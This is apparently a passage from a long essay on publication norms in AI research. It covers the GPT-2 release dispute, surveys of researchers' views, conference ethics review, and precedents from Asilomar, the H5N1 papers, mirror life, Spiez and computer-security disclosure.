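Some experience carries over from year to year at NeurIPS because some ethics review chairs have served more than once. Raji chaired the review in 2021 and 2022, Cherie Poland in 2022 and 2023, and Stephanie Hyland in 2026 after co-chairing with Jiahao Chen in 2025 (Chen and Hyland, 2025). The 2022 chairs also reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started internal reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. Unlike a conference's review, an internal review can take place before a project begins.

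The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, went further towards a permanent body. According to ACL's *ethical review recommendations*, its ethics committee has three co-chairs who serve for five years and six members who serve for three, drawn evenly from three regions of the world. Separate chairs handle the papers that reviewers flag. Such a committee can build experience and remember old cases, as Ovadya and Whittlestone hoped a regular workshop would. However, its members are appointed, so a student with a difficult result can't just join the discussion.

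## What surveys and interviews show about researchers' views

The organisers of the March 2019 dinner polled only 20 researchers. Of two larger studies, one used a questionnaire in autumn 2019 and the other used long interviews between 2019 and 2021. Both are now dated, since they record what researchers thought when GPT-2 and GPT-3 were new. They suggest that most researchers accepted some discussion of harm before publication, but many doubted that preventing harm was their job.

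### Support for review before publication

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed machine learning researchers between 16 September and 13 October 2019, when OpenAI had released all but the largest version of GPT-2. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and offered one respondent in ten a $250 gift card. Of those emailed, 524 people (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

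Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how far they agreed that "Machine learning research institutions (including firms, governments, and universities) should practice pre-publication review." They defined such review as "a strong norm or policy" of discussing the ethics of publication whenever work has "some chance of adverse impacts". The discussion had to be informed (involving the lead and senior authors), substantive (lasting at least an hour) and serious (able to lead to real decisions, such as leaving out part of the research). They also asked respondents to allow for the burdens of review, including researchers' time.

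Seven months after the GPT-2 announcement, a majority of the 373 people who answered favoured review: 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed. Another 19% somewhat disagreed, 14% strongly disagreed and 6% didn't know. Twitter might have given the opposite impression, since the third who disagreed were numerous enough to dominate an online argument.

The definition is easy to meet, though. A research team could do so by talking among themselves for an hour, with no outsider present and nobody able to overrule them. Zhang and colleagues did not ask about expert panels, workshops or a standing forum, and a respondent who liked the idea of an hour's discussion with co-authors might have strongly opposed a review board. Words like "informed" and "serious" are also hard to disagree with. However, the reminder about cost pushed answers the other way, and respondents could not choose a neutral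 option.

The 59% has a margin of error of about five points either way. Non-response is a bigger problem. Only 223 of the 3,030 researchers contacted (7%) are known to have agreed, and the views of those who did not answer are unknown. Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and found no worrying bias overall. But a third of the respondents were doctoral students, compared with a fifth of the non-respondents, and respondents had a lower average h-index (14 against 20), a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it. The survey therefore leans towards junior people, who seldom make the final decision on what a lab publishes.

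Support for review was higher among respondents who were more familiar with AI safety research, which Zhang and colleagues described as work on making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. It was also higher among those who thought such research deserved higher priority. On a scale from −2 to 2, the predicted gap in support between someone new to the idea of AI safety and someone who had worked on it was only about half a point. Reading about safety may make people more cautious, or cautious people may read more about safety. The respondents who knew the subject best did not clearly want to share less of their research, so they apparently saw review as compatible with openness in general.

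### Which outputs should be public

Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share seven kinds of output. On the scale, 3 meant that researchers "are encouraged to share", 4 meant that they need a very strong reason not to, and 5 meant that they must share every time. Between 143 and 174 people rated each kind. The table shows the average scores alongside OpenAI's first release of GPT-2.

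| Output | Average score (0 to 5) | OpenAI, February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| General description of methods | 4.81 | Published |
| Results | 4.63 | Published |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | Published in a technical paper |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | Described in the paper |
| Code | 3.74 | Only the code to generate text |
| Training data | 3.54 | Withheld |
| Trained model | 3.46 | Only a much smaller version |

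With GPT-2, OpenAI held back material from exactly the three categories that researchers felt least strongly about sharing. In the survey, 84% said that authors must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. The other 78% were not necessarily worried about misuse, since some may have been thinking of commercial secrets or the trouble of hosting large files. The survey also came after the GPT-2 dispute, which may have shifted people's answers. Still, the expectation that OpenAI broke was weaker than the company's angriest critics implied.

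Academic and industry researchers did not differ significantly in these answers, which is surprising because people often described the dispute as one between universities and companies. Geography may matter more. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave trained models an average of 4.04, compared with 3.29 for Europe and 3.16 for North America. Each of these groups had 45 people or fewer, so a larger sample might show a smaller gap. But the best-known meetings on publication took place in North America and Europe, and their organisers could easily have mistaken a regional view for the view of the whole field.

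### Whose job it is to prevent harm

A questionnaire can show how many people disagreed with review, but not why. Shevlane interviewed 37 people from universities and companies, some of them more than once, usually for about an hour. He met some at conferences and sent bulk emails to other authors, most of whom never replied. He suspects that those who did were unusually interested in risk or publication. A few declined because they didn't think about such things and preferred to get on with their research, and a workshop would need to attract people like them. Some interviewees treated him almost like a journalist and defended the existing system. His interviews show how people defend their opinions when pressed, but not how common those opinions are.

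When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it acted as if scientists could harm society through their publications and had a duty to limit that harm. Shevlane heard several objections to this view, and they had little to do with how dangerous GPT-2 was.

Some researchers held that scientists produce knowledge and that knowledge is good for society. Shevlane asked the most senior researcher at a large industry lab what they would do with a model they expected to do more harm than good. The researcher could not think of such a case, reasoning that knowledge is a net benefit in the end. Shevlane counters that a trained model is a machine as well as knowledge, and that its makers often don't understand it. When he asked a few researchers how much AI research could be relevant to surveillance, one guessed over half and another said probably all of it, in principle.

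Other interviewees accepted that AI could do harm but thought the remedy lay outside the research community. A US researcher said that stopping misuse means stopping the use, which is a matter for policy and beyond the research community's reach. A professor who also worked for a large technology company said that a person can stab someone in the eye with a pen, and that society determines what a technology does. A doctoral student in Canada expected everything they worked on to be "pretty harmful", but carried on because somebody else would do it otherwise. Shevlane considers this a convenient way to disown responsibility, but grants that it has some truth because researchers who post a model online lose any say over its use.

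The gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of adapting it has led people to opposite conclusions about whether governance should focus on the original developer, so better cost estimates would not settle the disagreement. Researchers at the software company Salesforce estimated that training GPT-2 cost $250,000, while adapting a finished model to a new task could cost as little as $3. They took this as a reason not to focus on the developer, since so much happens after release. An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane interviewed concluded from a similar contrast that the developer matters most, because it gives up its only chance to influence the model's use when it uploads the weights.

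Many AI researchers also objected to the publicity, fearing that alarming news stories would create expectations the field could not meet, and that funding would dry up when it disappointed. A doctoral student at Cambridge told Shevlane that researchers have one conversation about AI risk quietly among themselves and another in public. If the quiet conversation is franker, that is a reason to hold some meetings in private, but also a reason for outsiders to want to hear what is said.

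Whittlestone and Ovadya traced disagreements over publication mostly to beliefs about risks, efficacy and future needs. The interviews partly fit this, since opponents of new rules mostly argued that controlling AI was futile, and seldom that it was safe. But beliefs about responsibility are a separate matter, because a researcher may agree that misuse is likely and that delaying publication would help, and still think the government should deal with it. Including officials in a workshop could at least show whether any government is ready to do so.

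### Why worry turned into more research

OpenAI gave outside researchers only limited access to GPT-2, and researchers at the University of Washington decided they could not do useful work with that access. They built Grover, a model that both writes fake news and detects it. They argued that the best way to detect machine-written text is to use a model that can write it, and many of the people Shevlane later interviewed cited this argument as a reason for openness.

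Shevlane asked Grover's lead author why releasing a generator with its detector would make the world safer, when handing out 1,000 machine guns with 1,000 bulletproof vests would not. The author agreed about the guns but thought researchers, at least, should be able to study them. He also conceded that detectors are not enough, since platforms have to install them and the public has to care. A researcher at another large lab thought the argument for releasing both was motivated reasoning, because people can probably evade the detectors. A doctoral student at Berkeley said that testing a model in the open shows whether anyone can misuse it, but only when it is too late.

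Shevlane thinks incentives explain why researchers turned from asking whether to publish a language model to asking whether a program can detect its output. Researchers advance by publishing papers, and their usual methods are building models and measuring them. No experiment can answer the first question, but the second makes a good paper. One of his interviewees called Grover a smart move academically. Focusing on detection also keeps machine learning researchers in charge. An OpenAI employee said that AI researchers can help a great deal with detection but have no idea how someone might use such a model to topple a government in East Africa, while experts on disinformation do.

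This criticism can go too far. Shevlane thinks the staged release suffered because OpenAI did not involve more outside researchers. The Grover team and the Brown students who copied GPT-2 were partly reacting to their lack of access, so OpenAI's caution helped produce the copies that undermined it. One of his OpenAI sources recalled a colleague pointing out in April 2019 that the lab was nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions. Technical work was necessary, but it was not enough to decide what to publish.

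The habit persists in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which treats the dangers of downloadable models as research problems and looks for technical ways to reduce and monitor them. It is more candid than the Grover argument was, since it says that nobody knows how well the safeguards will work and that some models might enable serious misuse even with them. A workshop of machine learning researchers will tend to produce this kind of agenda. Several people from other fields would have to attend to keep the discussion on whether to release models.

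### Trusted organisations and powerful ones

Zhang and colleagues asked how much respondents trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations such as AAAI averaged 2.12, the Partnership on AI 1.89, OpenAI 1.50, Google 1.35, the US government 0.94 and Facebook 0.58. About a hundred people or slightly more rated each organisation. Running a meeting is a much smaller task than shaping AI, but the ratings suggest that researchers would be more willing to accept an invitation from a scientific society than from a lab that builds AI models.

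The trusted organisations had little power. A Partnership employee stressed this to Shevlane and did not want to take a strong position before AI researchers had been "brought along". Another interviewee said, "Leverage in this space is being attached to a big computer." A doctoral student in Europe said that a company that pays its researchers $200,000 a year can insist that they follow its rules, but that this is much harder in academia.

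Salesforce consulted the Partnership before fully releasing CTRL, a language model like GPT-2, in September 2019. Salesforce's paper presented this as an alternative to self-governance and claimed that the Partnership's experts had drawn on values from across society. A Partnership employee described a more limited process to Shevlane. The Partnership had no procedure for such requests, and none of its member organisations took part. Its staff sent Salesforce a list of questions, such as why the researchers might regret publication a year later. Salesforce answered them privately, sent back a summary of its conclusions and later told Shevlane that the answers were confidential. The staff had signed non-disclosure agreements, and they never recommended release.

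Shevlane judged that this engagement with society was more for show than substantive. The questions may still have made the Salesforce team think harder, but there is no way to check. The episode shows how easily a company can use the reputation of a trusted body that has no fixed procedure. Publishing the questions and answers would have made this more difficult.

The March 2019 dinner may have had more effect. According to a Partnership employee, one guest, a leader at a major industry lab who had recently designed its internal review of papers, left keen to look into adding a check for malicious uses. This account is second-hand, and Shevlane does not report whether the lab added the check. But a small meeting could plausibly matter in this way, because one person with authority over a company's papers can change more than many sympathetic academics can.

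### What people say and what they do

Ticking "somewhat agree" takes no effort, and neither study followed people to see what they did with their own papers. A rough test came in 2020, when NeurIPS asked every author for a short statement on broader impacts, which is less work than an hour's discussion with senior colleagues. Many researchers objected, and Shevlane found the statements generally poor.

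This may not be hypocrisy, because the survey question covered only work with some chance of harm, and the most common complaint about the statements was that most papers carry no particular risk. A researcher could sincerely support review of dangerous papers and believe they had never written one. Shevlane thinks the structure of the field encourages this belief, since thousands of papers each add a little to what AI can do and hardly any single paper looks responsible for the result.

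Researchers act on some of their convictions. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a US military contract, and Google decided not to renew it. In the survey, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation worked on lethal autonomous weapons. But these were objections to an employer's choice of project, whereas researchers who hold back a paper give up their own credit for it. Neither the survey nor the petition shows how many would do that.

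The two studies also reflect a similar outlook. Allan Dafoe, whom OpenAI had consulted about GPT-2, co-wrote the survey paper and has written with Shevlane on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse. Their interest in the subject probably influenced the questions, though it does not bias the counts.

### Later evidence on opinion

Concern about AI in general seems to have grown in the late 2010s. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 68% of respondents wanted more priority for AI safety research, up from 47% in a similar 2016 survey that used a different definition. In a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, which Shevlane cites, 36% of language researchers thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. Neither figure measures what respondents wanted to do about publication.

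In the more recent survey *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024), researchers who preferred open-source models said that others could verify the results and that less wealthy users could get access. Defenders of open release cited mostly the same benefits in 2019, but these researchers now depend on such models for their own work.

*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports that about 70% of respondents believed publishing rejected papers with their authors' names could deter low-quality submissions written by AI. As the full title indicates, respondents also worried about resubmission bias, meaning that a public rejection might count against a paper at the next conference. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute once proposed a public list of papers that conferences had rejected as dangerous, which would raise the same worry more strongly.

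None of these surveys repeats the 2019 question on review before publication, so they can't show whether support for such review has risen or fallen. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus among experts that openness should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much releasing a model's weights raises or lowers a danger compared with what is already available. This standard would have helped in 2019, when some critics compared GPT-2 with its predecessor and OpenAI compared it with a world without such models. People could still disagree about what counts as already available, particularly when the closest alternative is another lab's unpublished model.

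## Meetings on risky research in biology, chemistry and computer security

Biologists, chemists and computer security specialists held meetings about dangerous research long before machine learning researchers did. People who want regular meetings in AI often cite these precedents, as Whittlestone and Ovadya did on their 2019 poster. The earlier meetings were less like an AI workshop on publication than the citations suggest, because several dealt mainly with which experiments to do and did not address publishing the results.

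### The Asilomar conference of 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that an altered bacterium could escape from a laboratory and make people ill. A committee of American scientists called for an international meeting, and researchers suspended some of the work in 1974, as Peterson (2010) recounts in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. The conference met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California from 24 to 27 February 1975.

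*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, describes how the participants were chosen. The chairs of the scientific sessions picked some, others were doing or planning recombinant DNA experiments, and the rest were experts who could help to assess the hazards. The organisers limited attendance to encourage frank discussion, and did not ask governments or scientific bodies to send official representatives. Of the 155 participants, 83 came from American institutions and 51 from institutions abroad, and 21 were journalists.

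The organisers taped the sessions but promised participants that the tapes would go only into an archive. They published no proceedings and asked the National Academy of Sciences, the conference's sponsor, to forbid copying of the tapes. As a result, nobody else could later check the arguments that reporters heard.

Small groups of specialists met once or twice beforehand to choose speakers and draft recommendations. Participants held unplanned workshops in their free time at the conference on designing safer bacteria for the experiments. Berg and colleagues thought these sessions were one reason almost everyone accepted the final recommendations. At the end of the third day the organisers drafted a provisional statement, which the participants debated section by section, voting on amendments by show of hands. They agreed that most of the research could go ahead if each experiment had adequate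 containment, both physical (a secure laboratory) and biological (organisms unlikely to survive outside it).

Unlike the participants at Asilomar, those at the AI meetings on publication rarely had a draft to vote on. They also faced a harder question, because a lab cannot contain a model's weights after publishing them. At Asilomar, someone who feared an experiment could ask for stricter containment instead of a ban, and the experimenters could usually provide it.

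The vote at Asilomar was not binding. The provisional statement had a section on monitoring compliance, but the participants never discussed it. The organisers left the section out of the final text, partly because it mainly suited American institutions, and attached an outline of a possible system as an appendix. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow, but companies that took no NIH money were not bound by them.

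The historian J. Benjamin Hurlbut argued in *Remembering the Future*, a book chapter on Asilomar's legacy in science and law, that the conference narrowed public questions about genetic engineering to technical ones that scientists could answer. The organisers asked how to do the experiments safely, and so assumed that scientists should do them and should judge what was safe.

The conference records largely support him. Four of the five subjects on the programme were scientific, and the fifth covered ethics and law. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* opens by predicting that the technique will revolutionise molecular biology and have practical uses. People who doubted that the research should happen at all were unlikely to be invited. Scientists may have had other reasons to settle the matter themselves, such as the risks of legal liability and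 future legislation, which Katja Grace considered in a study of the conference published by an AI safety institute.

In the organisers' defence, only people who understood the experiments could design the precautions, and a four-day meeting could hardly have settled what society wanted from genetic engineering. Hurlbut's criticism applies more strongly to people who later copied the conference. According to an essay reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Asilomar's real legacy is less any rule it made than its approach of scientists governing themselves and expecting public trust in return.

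Asilomar also did not prevent the main public alarm, which came later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on Harvard's plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory. People who lived near the laboratories had not been at Asilomar, but at the hearings residents could question the scientists. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* presents the Cambridge hearing as an early case of public participation in regulating science, and as one that shaped the biotechnology industry.

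Another weakness of the conference as a model for publication norms is that its participants were worried about accidents, and deliberate misuse was not among the five subjects on the programme. Their recommendations covered how to do experiments and did not restrict what anyone could publish.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu was much closer to the one over GPT-2. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the virus so that it could spread between ferrets, to learn how natural viruses might become more dangerous. They submitted their papers to leading journals. NIH had funded both studies and already had a standing American body to consult, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The Partnership on AI had this board in mind when it suggested a permanent advisory body for AI.

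In December 2011 the board advised the authors and journals to remove key details from both papers. It was concerned about bioterrorism and the accidental release of the viruses, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). Under its plan, the authors would publish their general findings and selected scientists would receive the full information, as National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explained.

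The board had a broad membership and saw the papers before publication, as many proposals for AI would require, but a public dispute still followed. Science's *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (2012) reported that the board's recommendation was followed by an uproar, and that some people thought nobody should have done the experiments. The board itself had asked whether the teams should have used stricter containment. The teams had already made the viruses by then, just as OpenAI had already trained GPT-2 when it began to ask what to release.

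Nature and Science agreed in principle to remove the details, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. Their condition was that the US government develop a way to give the details to those who needed them. This was not ready when the board met again in March. Flu researchers had meanwhile announced a voluntary pause on experiments of this kind, which lasted about a year.

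In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a confidential consultation, where both teams explained their work. Kawaoka told reporters that data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild had clarified the threat, but he would not give details, citing confidentiality. The group recommended publishing the papers in full. Paul Keim, the chair of the NSABB, attended and was reportedly disappointed.

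The following month the board considered revised versions of both papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full and by 12 to 6 to let Fouchier publish his data, methods and conclusions after further scientific review and revision. The director of NIH and the US health secretary accepted the advice in April, as Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*.

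The board may have changed its advice because the new information and revised manuscripts persuaded it, which would suggest that the discussion worked. It may also have given in to pressure from flu researchers, and confidentiality made it hard for outsiders to tell which explanation was right. The 12 to 6 vote shows that informed people can still disagree after reading the same paper and discussing it for two days.

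The plan for partial publication also needed someone to decide who would see the withheld details and to send them out. Advisers can recommend that a lab share a model only with trusted researchers, but unless someone runs the access scheme, as OpenAI did for GPT-2, the lab must choose between full release and none.

On 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's meeting, the US government issued a policy on overseeing research that could be misused. It required funding agencies to review their existing projects, so that they would be less likely to first learn of a dangerous result when it was published. The policy appears in the National Academies' *Official Statements*, a list of documents from the dispute.

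### Mirror life and the return to Asilomar

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life on Earth almost always uses only one. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. No one has made one, but scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise a mirror bacterium and that the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria could not control it.

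*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) traces the first warnings about mirror life to 1992. The EU, the US and China still funded projects on it, some as recently as 2019. The subject drew wide attention in December 2024, when 38 scientists published a warning in Science with a 299-page technical report. Many of them had previously intended to make mirror organisms, according to the Institut Pasteur. The scientists estimated that the first one was at least a decade away.

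Since nobody was about to publish a way to make a mirror bacterium, no career or product depended on the outcome. The group then helped set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to organise meetings. The first conference took place at the Institut Pasteur in Paris on 12 and 13 June 2025. It began with a public symposium, which people could also watch online. On the second day, nearly a hundred invited specialists, officials and research funders held closed workshops.

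The participants concluded that mirror organisms carried grave risks and few benefits, that nobody should create them, and that funders should refuse to pay for attempts. A few scientists had suggested making mirror organisms to study the danger, but David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, replied that this would turn a hypothetical risk into a real one. The Institut Pasteur added that researchers could learn much of what they needed without making one.

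The Institut Pasteur gave its account of the agreement as the meeting's host, and its president sat on the fund's advisory committee. Still, the participants published a meeting report that September, and the public could watch the first day. Outsiders therefore had more information for judging this meeting than the Asilomar conference, and far more than for the March 2019 dinner on AI publication norms.

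In Paris, Hervé Chneiweiss, who chairs the ethics committee of the French medical research institute Inserm, explicitly compared the initiative with Asilomar, calling it "the second major instance of self-regulation by the scientific community". The Institut Pasteur said that scientists should not decide without citizens and their representatives, and it reported that many scientists wanted formal regulation. That position answers part of Hurlbut's criticism, but the invited specialists still wrote the recommendations on the closed day.

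In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos organised an anniversary summit, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", at the site of the original Asilomar conference. It covered biotechnology in general, while the mirror-life meetings dealt with one danger. Those meetings continued in Manchester in September 2025, where biologists, engineers and policymakers discussed mirror life at the annual conference on engineering synthetic life, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of 'Mirror Life'* (2025). Another workshop, near the US Capitol, led Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025) to argue for a new agreement between science and society in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life*. In September 2026 the National University of Singapore co-hosted a further meeting.

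Scientists' own warning about mirror life caused much of the public alarm. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from a Geneva science and diplomacy foundation, notes that public concern has grown significantly since 2024 but is mostly about an organism that does not exist, while researchers are using individual mirror molecules to develop medicines. Early discussion of a danger can therefore harm useful work that shares its name, even if it reveals nothing to would-be attackers.

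In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for a global forum on governing mirror life, and a UNESCO committee has called for a worldwide moratorium, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. That July, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) banned federal funding for a category of dangerous research that includes creating mirror organisms.

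The meetings may have helped to put mirror organisms on that list, but they did not start the policy. *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research*, in Becker's Hospital Review, notes that the policy carries out an executive order on risky biological research in general, which the president signed in May 2025, a month before the Paris conference. The policy mentions mirror organisms in a footnote to the first of seven kinds of dangerous outcome.

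Under the policy, scientists who receive federal money can lose access to federal life sciences funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report dangerous results. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, although failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal money. The policy is weaker still on publication. It suggests that journals consider setting up their own review procedures and requires authors to describe their precautions only if a journal asks. It mostly exempts research done purely on computers, but the White House science office will convene a group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

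There is still no global ban, and The Straits Times reports that scientists disagree about how early research toward a mirror bacterium should stop, since many of the steps are also useful for making medicines. Biologists could easily agree not to make the organism itself because almost nobody wanted it. A meeting on AI could probably agree just as easily that nobody should publish a model that lets anyone start an epidemic. That agreement would help little with the decisions labs actually face, which are about less capable but useful models.

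### The Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons

Switzerland started the Spiez Convergence conferences in 2014 to assess whether advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. Participants look for problems that no one has yet raised. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers choose topics and speakers by how much the research could affect those treaties. The speakers come from universities and from companies of all sizes, and government arms control officials also take part.

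The Chemical Weapons Convention has a scientific advisory board, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no effective process for reviewing new science. Its member states have not agreed on any of the proposals for one, so they rely on individual members to take the initiative. The Spiez conference fills part of this gap, but it makes no decisions for the members of either treaty. Its participants do not vote on what researchers may do or publish, and the conference places no obligations on them beyond existing law.

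Its best-known result came after the organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new medicines, to speak at the 2021 conference about how others could misuse such AI. "The thought had never previously struck us", its researchers wrote later, as quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). While preparing the talk, they examined their own model and found that it could also propose highly toxic chemicals, though they made none of them.

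The company's researchers presented the work at Spiez and then published a warning in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence in March 2022. They wrote it with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who later spoke at the mirror-life symposium in Paris, and Cédric Invernizzi of the Spiez Laboratory, which co-organises the series. They recommended that:

- scientists discuss misuse at major conferences
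- funding applications include statements on broader impact
- developers let people use models through a controlled online service and give out code and data only on request
- authorities set up a hotline for reporting people who work on toxic molecules for harmful purposes
- universities teach students, particularly in computing, how others might misuse AI

Brackmann and colleagues, including Invernizzi, reported that other speakers had reacted similarly when asked what harm their research could do. They concluded that scientists who are unaware of possible misuse are often a bigger problem than scientists with bad intentions. This is the organisers' own judgement, and people with bad intentions would presumably not accept an invitation to an arms control conference, but the company's account supports it. Its researchers had worked on the subject for decades, and the invitation prompted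 them to consider possible harm when their training and their field's rules had not.

The episode also shows the attention hazard that Ovadya and Whittlestone described. A conference for specialists led to a public paper, then to press coverage such as Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The warning reached other drug companies, as intended, but it could also have reached people who had not thought of such a misuse. The organisers said the finding needed context, since any new compound used as a weapon would already be illegal and older chemical weapons remain the likelier threat. They also pointed to 3D printing, which participants at an earlier conference had feared would help people make weapons equipment. It has not developed in that direction so far, and Brackmann and colleagues valued the chance to return to a topic and correct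 a first impression, which a single workshop cannot offer.

The four precedents have little in common except that the meetings themselves bound nobody:

| Meeting | Who took part | Outcome | What made people comply | Public alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | Invited scientists and journalists | Research may proceed with containment | NIH grant conditions from 1976 | Mostly afterwards |
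| H5N1 reviews, 2011–2012 | An appointed board; invited experts at the WHO | Remove details, then publish | Nothing; the journals chose whether to follow | After the board's first advice |
| Mirror-life meetings, 2025–2026 | Invited specialists, funders and officials; the public on the first day in Paris | Nobody should create mirror organisms | US funding ban from July 2026 | Began with the scientists' own warning |
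| Spiez, since 2014 | Invited speakers and arms control officials | No joint decisions | Existing treaties only | After the company published |

In biology, the rules that lasted came from research funders. A university laboratory can rarely do an expensive experiment without a grant, so a funder can act on a meeting's conclusions even if some scientists reject them. A foundation or government agency could attach similar conditions to academic AI projects, but companies pay for the largest models themselves, and no outside funder had comparable power over OpenAI when it was deciding what to do with GPT-2.

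### Ethics workshops and disclosure in computer security

Computer security researchers often attack systems in order to study them, so their ethical disputes concern how they do research as much as what they publish. Some of them founded the Workshop on Ethics in Computer Security Research, which met in 2010, 2011 and 2012 alongside a conference on financial cryptography. Like the workshops that Ovadya and Whittlestone later proposed for AI, it had researchers present papers at an established conference.

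In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, which adapted the ethical principles of medical and behavioural research to computing. Under these principles, researchers should respect the people their work affects, weigh benefits against harms, distribute both fairly, and respect the law and the public interest. The principles are guidance that researchers can satisfy in different ways. In 2015 the SIGCOMM conference committee still debated at length what counted as acceptable when it received its disputed paper on internet censorship.

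Security conferences have also written ethics clauses into their calls for papers. These typically ask authors to explain what they did to prevent harm and, if they found a flaw, how they told the people responsible for the affected system. A programme committee can reject a paper on ethical grounds. The clauses have lasted longer than the workshop, probably because authors encounter them every year whether or not they are interested in ethics. Similarly, NeurIPS kept its ethics review after 2020 but apparently not the workshop on broader impacts.

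Coordinated disclosure, the practice that AI researchers cite most often, did not come out of any one meeting. A researcher who finds a software flaw and the software's vendor often disagree about how long the vendor should have to fix the flaw before it becomes public, but both know that the vendor has to be told and is supposed to fix it.

People follow this practice mostly out of self-interest and concern for their reputations. A vendor that ignores a report risks having the flaw made public before a patch is ready, and a researcher who publishes without warning risks the disapproval of colleagues. No workshop has to decide each case, because the same two roles, vendor and researcher, keep recurring.

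### Whether the lessons of software apply to AI

In the dispute over GPT-2, OpenAI's critics drew comparisons to computer security as much as OpenAI did. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) includes interviews with several of these critics. One of the Brown University students who had replicated GPT-2 objected that OpenAI's delay lasted months, while software researchers often wait only about one month before publishing a flaw. Richard Socher of Salesforce justified releasing his team's language model by comparing it to security research tools, which defenders need to expose and prevent attacks.

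Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the comparison held. They asked whether publishing research helps attackers more than it helps defenders, and considered whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have discovered it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe called the "Goldilocks zone". In a release, scientific ideas mainly help skilled groups, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

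Defenders may also have found the result on their own. If they have not, publication helps them only when an effective defence exists, enough people work on it, and it can reach those who need it at a reasonable cost. The table applies these questions to an ordinary software flaw and to voice cloning, which criminals used to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone.

| Question | Software flaw | Voice cloning |
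|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, since flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Less often, since few people outside AI research would have the original insight |
| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Detection is imperfect, and people rely on voices to know who is speaking |
| Who has to act? | The vendor, often through an automatic update | Phone companies, employers and anyone who answers a call |

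Software flaws are better disclosed once the vendor has had time to prepare, but Shevlane and Dafoe found that other fields differ. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a weakness in the master-key systems used in many hotels and offices. He had followed the habits of a field where flaws are easy to fix, but the only complete remedy for this one was to replace the locks, building by building, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Publishing methods for enriching uranium in the 1960s would have been worse, because knowing how to make a nuclear weapon does little to help anyone defend against one.

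They compared much of AI to locks, which are hard to fix, more than to software, which can be patched. AI systems imitate things people do, so attackers who use them exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice or assuming that a person wrote an online review. Changing such habits is slow, and a public that learns to doubt everything it reads will also doubt what is true. Warning society about fake text is therefore a much weaker remedy than a software patch.

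A common argument for publishing is that AI can detect its own misuse, as the team behind the fake-news model Grover argued. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed to the team's finding that articles that got past a detector were harder to catch unless the detector trained on many new examples. A freely available detector can therefore also help attackers, who can use it to screen their articles. A detector for cloned voices might require a phone company to monitor calls and would sometimes flag real people. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers and may not need a publication to learn about a threat, although a small bank might.

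Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it, and that this would happen more often than in computer security. They called their analysis preliminary and left out other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, scientific progress and outside scrutiny of labs. Someone can accept their argument and still favour publishing a model because it would be useful to thousands of honest people.

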